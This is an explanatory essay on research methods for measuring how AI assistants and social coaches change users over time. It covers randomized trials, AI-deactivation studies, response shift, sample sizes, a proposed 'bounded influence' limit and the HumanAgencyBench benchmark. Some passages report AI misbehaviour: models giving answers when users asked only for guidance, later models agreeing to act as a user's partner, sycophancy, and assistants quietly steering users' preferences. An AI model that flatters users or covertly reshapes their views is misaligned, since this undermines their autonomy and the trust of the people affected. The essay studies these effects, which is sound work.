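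Researchers need her baseline path, which is how she would have changed over the same year without the AI, or with a different one. Nobody can observe it, because Maya lives the year only once. The usual solution is to give the coach to a random half of a group of similar people and calculate

effect of the coach = average change with it − average change without it.

This estimates the effect on an average participant, but not what the coach did to Maya in particular.

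In a good study, researchers would also ask people who deal with the user about her behavior, since she may misjudge it herself. They would include a withdrawal test, stopping the coaching to see what she does without it. They would also ask whether she endorses the coaching, both before it starts and after it ends.

### Choosing the comparison

A chatbot can look helpful or useless depending on what it is compared with. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which students spent two weeks texting a chatbot, texting a first-year student they didn't know, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Students reported a less negative mood after chatting with the bot than after journaling. But only those who had texted another student were less lonely at the end. A developer and a critic could both cite this trial by choosing different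 comparisons.

Researchers can also compare one AI with another. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of the model Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from warm and eager for a relationship to cold and formal. They had 2,026 British adults talk to an assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A similar trial could vary how readily AI coaches supply finished wording. This would help a developer choose between designs, but it wouldn't show whether people would be better off with no coach.

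### What friends and family notice

An early trial of a chatbot coach shows why reports from people other than the user matter. *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) tested PEACH, a smartphone app that coached people for three months towards a change they had chosen, such as becoming more outgoing. People who wanted to increase a trait reported an increase (*d* = 0.52), and people who wanted to decrease one reported a decrease (*d* = −0.58). Friends, relatives and partners also noticed the increases (*d* = 0.35), but the decreases they reported (*d* = −0.22) could be due to chance. The changes were still present three months after the coaching ended.

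Participants may have exaggerated how much they had changed, or their friends may have missed changes that are hard to see from outside, such as worrying less. Dropout also makes the results less certain. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* (Olaru, Stieger and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 552 of the 1,523 people who filled in the first questionnaire also filled in the one at three months. People who gave up because nothing was changing would be missing from the results. The comparison group waited only one month before getting the app, so the trial has no group without the app to compare against in later months.

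When Olaru and colleagues compared people with others who were working on a different trait, observers generally reported only small changes that could be chance. Participants had recruited these observers, mostly from people very close to them, who may have known what change the participants wanted. A study of Maya should therefore ask both her sister and someone who doesn't know she has a coach.

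### When coaching changes the rating scale

Response shift is another problem with self-reports. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, define it as an effect that occurs when a real change in what a questionnaire is meant to measure doesn't fully explain the change in people's answers. In one of their examples, someone rates their back pain 5 out of 10, then has the far worse pain of a kidney stone, and afterwards rates the same back pain 3.

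The term dates from 1979, when G. S. Howard and colleagues studied people on a course meant to make them less dogmatic. After the course, participants rated themselves as more dogmatic than they had before it, yet said in interviews that it had helped. Howard argued that they had learned to recognise dogmatism in themselves. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* reports that the course taught communication skills, so social coaching could well have the same effect.

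Suppose that Maya rates her own tact at 7 out of 10 in January and at 6 in December. By then her coach has taught her to notice remarks that she used to miss, and when she looks back she rates her January self at 3. Then

apparent change = 6 − 7 = −1

change by her December standard = 6 − 3 = 3

response shift = 3 − 7 = −4.

Howard proposed asking people to rate their earlier selves in this way, which researchers call a then-test. But Vanier and colleagues note that people who expect to have improved may remember their earlier skill as worse than it was, even if they haven't improved. Maya's gain of 3 points could come partly from her belief that a year of coaching must have helped.

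A comparison group doesn't solve the problem of people changing how they rate themselves over time. *Depression Reappraisal and Treatment Effect* describes a trial with 155 patients in which psychotherapy changed how people rated their symptoms more than medication did, which hid part of the psychotherapy patients' improvement. Like psychotherapy, coaching teaches people to examine themselves, so it could change how the coached group rates itself without changing how the comparison group does.

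A safer method would be to have Maya rate the same ten messages for tact in January and in December. If her rating of the line about the car falls from 6 to 2, her standard has become stricter, and researchers can allow for that. They can also ask about events, such as how often she interrupted her sister last Sunday, instead of qualities.

Correcting for every shift would be a mistake, however, because some shifts are the changes in character that researchers are looking for. Vanier and colleagues also describe shifts in which people change how much weight they give each part of a concept, or what they think the concept includes. If Maya used to think that being a good sister meant telling the truth and now thinks it also means being gentle, her answers have changed because her values have changed.

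### Giving people an AI

In a repeated-exposure study, researchers assign people to use an AI for days or weeks, as in the three-week study of sycophantic AI and the five-day study of personalised assistants. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports a much larger study in France. The researchers asked some people to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. Those who had the conversations became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, and ate more dinners alone. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, the trial had 12,365 participants, and people enjoyed the conversations despite these effects.

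The count of solitary dinners is especially useful because response shift can hardly affect it. But participants were asked to talk to an AI every day, which isn't how most people use it, and the researchers relied on them to count the days they did. *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the plan for the trial, suggests that any harm could come from the AI replacing friends, or from talking about one's problems every day, which may lead to brooding. A comparison group that wrote about its problems in a diary could help separate these explanations.

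### Taking the AI away

Deactivation reverses this design by having people who already use AI stop. In the experiment that Zhao and colleagues published in November 2026, 306 American ChatGPT users had to give up AI assistants for 14 days, and a comparison group of 319 had to do so for one day. Giving the comparison group a similar task was meant to make its members less likely to guess the purpose or drop out. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

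| Outcome | Effect of 14 days without AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 |
| Loneliness, two weeks after the break | −0.16 |
| Contact in person | +0.18 |
| Feeling supported by others | +0.10 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 (could be chance) |
| Time spent working | −0.05 (could be chance) |

Participants also reported seeing more people each day, and the gap between the groups widened over the two weeks. The gap in time spent socialising also widened, though the average difference could be due to chance. Emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly. The larger figure for loneliness at follow-up doesn't show that the effect grew, because it comes from a different statistical model and only the 442 people who answered the last survey.

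About 42% of participants in the 14-day group mentioned better social contact when describing what had changed, and about as many mentioned little or no change. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of an AI. This suggests that an assistant can reduce social contact without giving advice about people, because users no longer need to ask others for small favours.

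It is less clear how far to trust the result. The 14-day group could earn $80 for complying and the one-day group $5.71. Everyone knew which group they were in, and people who feel well paid for a healthy-sounding break may describe their lives more favourably. If so, their reported mood should probably have improved too, but it didn't. Payment also affected who took part, since the study accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People who felt they couldn't deal with their family without it might have refused.

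Self-reports were a problem even for measuring AI use. At follow-up, people from the 14-day group reported using AI much less than the others reported. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in use between the groups could be due to chance.

Dropout was also higher in the one-day group, where the main study's final survey reached only 74% of people, compared with 86% in the 14-day group. If the least lonely people in the one-day group were the most likely to leave, those who remained would be lonelier on average, and the break would look better than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for the kinds of people who left, but that adjustment can't correct for differences they didn't measure.

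A stricter check, which the French researchers planned to use, is to remove the surplus from the group that lost fewer people and see how much the answer could change. Here the surplus is

(86 − 74) / 86,

or about 14% of the 14-day group. Removing the loneliest 14% from a bell curve lowers its average by about 0.25 standard deviations, and removing the least lonely 14% raises it by as much. For an effect of 0.10, the worst case would therefore probably include no benefit at all. That case is extreme, but it shows how much a small effect depends on who stays.

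The French trial makes the finding more credible, because adding AI conversations and taking AI away had opposite effects on loneliness. But neither trial tested social coaching. Zhao and colleagues' participants mostly used AI for practical tasks, and nobody measured whether they became more or less tactful.

Deactivation can also miss the most lasting effects. If two years with an assistant had made Maya permanently less patient, she would be just as impatient during a two-week break as after a one-day break, so comparing the two would show no difference. To find such a change, researchers need a comparison group that never had the assistant, as Liu and colleagues had in their short experiments on schoolwork.

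### Logs and population trends

Usage logs show what very large numbers of people choose to do with an AI coach, but not what they do after the chat or how they would have changed without the coaching.

Researchers can sometimes estimate long-term effects from public posts. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a comparison of Reddit posts by users of Replika, a companion chatbot, with posts by similar people. The Replika users wrote more and more about relationships, but their posts also showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Matching users with similar people can miss the reason someone started using a chatbot, though. In interviews, users often said they had turned to a companion during loneliness, grief or a breakup, and such people might have had a worse year anyway.

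Following the same people for longer helps establish what came first, but the answer can depend on the questionnaire. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for 12 months. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, more use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict later connection.

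Population trends, such as the spread of "delve" in podcasts, can reveal changes that trials miss. In a trial, people without an assistant still get messages that their friends wrote with one. If everyone's manners change together, the groups with and without an assistant may look alike even though AI has changed both.

| Design | What it shows best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated exposure | What an assigned kind of use does over days or weeks | How people would use the AI by choice |
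| Deactivation | What current users do without AI | Changes that outlast the break, and people who refuse to stop |
| Usage logs | What people ask for in ordinary life | What happens offline, and what would have happened without AI |
| Population trends | Changes across a society, including in people who don't use AI | Which of many possible causes was responsible |

### How many people a study needs

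Many of the effects found so far are around *d* = 0.2 or smaller, so the groups have to be large. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² / *d*².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real effect, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* if there is one. For *d* = 0.2,

*n* = 2 × 7.85 / 0.04 ≈ 393.

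Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed, to about 1,570 per group for *d* = 0.1. The French plan fits this formula, as Fréget and colleagues expected to need about 4,000 people per group to detect an effect of 0.06. Zhao and colleagues planned for an effect of at least 0.3. They measured loneliness repeatedly, which adds precision, but if there were no effect, chance would still produce a two-week result at least as large as theirs about 3% of the time (*p* = 0.028).

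These are the numbers of people who must finish the study. If a fifth drop out, a study that needs 393 per group has to start with 492. At the PEACH trial's dropout rate, it would have to start with almost 1,100 per group. Testing several outcomes also raises the number needed, because each one adds another chance of a false positive. Akbulut and colleagues aimed for 380 people per group to detect an effect of 0.3, partly because they were testing several outcomes and partly because they wanted at least a 90% chance of detecting it.

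### A budget for influence

If researchers could measure how far an assistant moves people from their baseline path, a developer could set a limit. Kanwal and Tran propose one under the name bounded influence. Let *θ*ₜ be a person's preferences at time *t*, π the way the assistant behaves, and π₀ the baseline. The gap at time *t* is

gapₜ = distance(expected *θ*ₜ under π, expected *θ*ₜ under π₀).

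An assistant is acceptable only if

gap₀ + gap₁ + … + gap_T ≤ *B*, and gapₜ ≤ δₘₐₓ at every *t*.

*B* is the budget for the whole period up to time *T*, and δₘₐₓ is the largest gap allowed at any one time.

Suppose researchers place Maya's preferences on a scale from blunt to gentle, and her first four weekly gaps are 0.45, 0.80, 1.05 and 1.20. The running totals are 0.45, 1.25, 2.30 and 3.50, so the total exceeds a budget of 3 in week four. If δₘₐₓ, the limit on a single weekly gap, is 1, the assistant would already have exceeded it in week three.

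Kanwal and Tran describe δₘₐₓ as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits distance from the baseline. Maya's distance grows more slowly over time, by 0.45 in the first week and 0.15 in the fourth, yet she exceeds the limit after most of the change has happened. To limit speed, δₘₐₓ would have to apply to the difference between each distance and the one before.

The budget has a similar problem, because a change Maya has already made counts against it again every week. If she stayed 1.20 from her baseline path, she would use up another 3 points every two and a half weeks. Any lasting change, even one she had wanted for years, would eventually exceed any fixed budget. Measurement errors add up too, because a distance can't be negative. If the coach had no effect but each weekly estimate had a typical error of 0.3, the errors alone would use up a budget of 3 in about 13 weeks.

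The limit also applies equally to changes of the same size, whether honest argument or flattery caused them. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other conditions. For example, an assistant shouldn't make people's factual beliefs less accurate, and people should endorse the outcome afterwards. But they judge endorsement by the person's preferences at the end, which the assistant may have shaped.

Kanwal and Tran also leave open the choice of *B* and π₀. They suggest that the baseline could be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. If the baseline is a human coach who would have moved Maya by 1.10, an AI coach that moves her by 1.20 has a gap of only 0.10. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline without intervention is a poor standard when someone is already on a harmful path, such as addiction.

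If the developer chose these numbers, it could pick a generous budget and a flattering baseline. Maya could choose her own, which fits the approval view, but a coach that talks to her every day could persuade her to raise the limit. Her sister might want a different limit. As a compromise, an outside body could set a default, which Maya could change through a settings page the coach can't discuss with her. Even then, the limit would rely on data from similar people, because nobody can observe her own baseline path.

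### Testing the model instead of the user

Developers release new models much faster than anyone can run a one-year trial, so it would help to test the models directly. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour that they think support people's ability to shape their own future, such as encouraging learning and leaving important decisions to the user. For each behaviour, a model wrote 500 requests from imaginary users, and another model graded the answers by deducting points for specific faults.

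Average scores for the six behaviours ranged from 24% to 42%. On encouraging learning, the average was 33.5%, and the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 62%. The imaginary user asked for guidance without the answer, but models typically explained the steps and then gave the answer. Claude models' scores on keeping social boundaries, such as declining to become the user's partner or financial adviser, fell from 89% to 94% for versions of Claude 3.5 to between 12% and 24% for Claude 4 models. These are all older models, but the drop shows how much a new version can change the way an assistant treats people.

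Sturgeon and colleagues don't want developers to treat the benchmark's scores as a ranking or a target. Each test is a single exchange, so it can't detect a coach that gradually takes over Maya's messages. The test of whether models respect users' values uses deliberately odd ones, such as caring a great deal about palindromes, so it provides little evidence about how models treat a preference for bluntness. People also disagree about whether refusing to act as someone's companion supports their agency. The benchmark can identify assistants worth studying, but measuring their effects on people requires a trial.

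### A one-year study

To separate the four views, a study would need to vary how the assistant works and collect the facts each view depends on. Researchers could recruit pairs of people who deal with each other often, such as Maya and her sister, and assign one member of each pair to one of four groups.

- No help: they use AI for other things, but not for personal messages or quarrels.
- Silent drafts: the assistant writes messages and lists the softest first, without comment.
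- Open drafts: the assistant offers the same drafts in the same order, but explains the order. Each month it reports how the user's messages have changed and asks whether to continue.
- Feedback: the assistant waits for the user's own attempt and then comments on it.

Comparing silent with open drafts would test how much openness matters, and comparing feedback with open drafts would test how much practice matters. The group without help would provide a baseline for change over time. All participants should get the same pay, agree at the start that the researchers will withhold some details until the end, and be free to leave at any time.

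In January, users would write down how they want to change and what kinds of influence they would refuse. They would rate a fixed set of messages, and each pair would record a conversation about a real disagreement. Every month, the other person would report events, such as whether the user had interrupted, apologised or refused a request. After eleven months, all the assistants would stop for four weeks. The pairs would then record another conversation, and raters who didn't know which group each pair was in would judge both recordings. Finally, users would say whether they endorsed how they had changed over the year, learn how their assistant had worked, and answer the same question again.

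| View | What would count against an assistant |
|---|---|
| Approval | Users didn't want the change in January, or reject it once they know how it happened |
| Process | Users changed without noticing, or by means they had said they would refuse, even if they are pleased |
| Character | Users handle the month without help worse than people who never had it |
| Other people have a say | The other person is worse off, or objects for good reason, even if the user is pleased |

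The results would be informative where the four views imply different verdicts. If people with silent drafts were as glad as people with open drafts, even after learning about the order, the two assistants would be equally acceptable on the approval view but not on the process view. If feedback left people more skilful but less satisfied, the approval and character views would support different products. If Maya and the raters were pleased but her sister missed her honesty, that would count against the coach only on the fourth view. The study couldn't show which view is right, but if such conflicts turned out to be rare, developers could often satisfy all four without having to choose.

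To detect an effect of *d* = 0.2 between any two groups if 35% of pairs drop out, the study would have to start with 393 / 0.65, or 605 pairs per group, and 2,420 pairs in all. The difference between silent and open drafts may well be smaller, which would require more pairs. Researchers would also have to keep the same version of the model running all year, since an update could change how the assistant behaves partway through. To learn whether people had become more alike, they could compare the variety of approaches within each group. It would be better to assign whole workplaces or schools to each group, because most of the people a user talks to would then have the same assistant.
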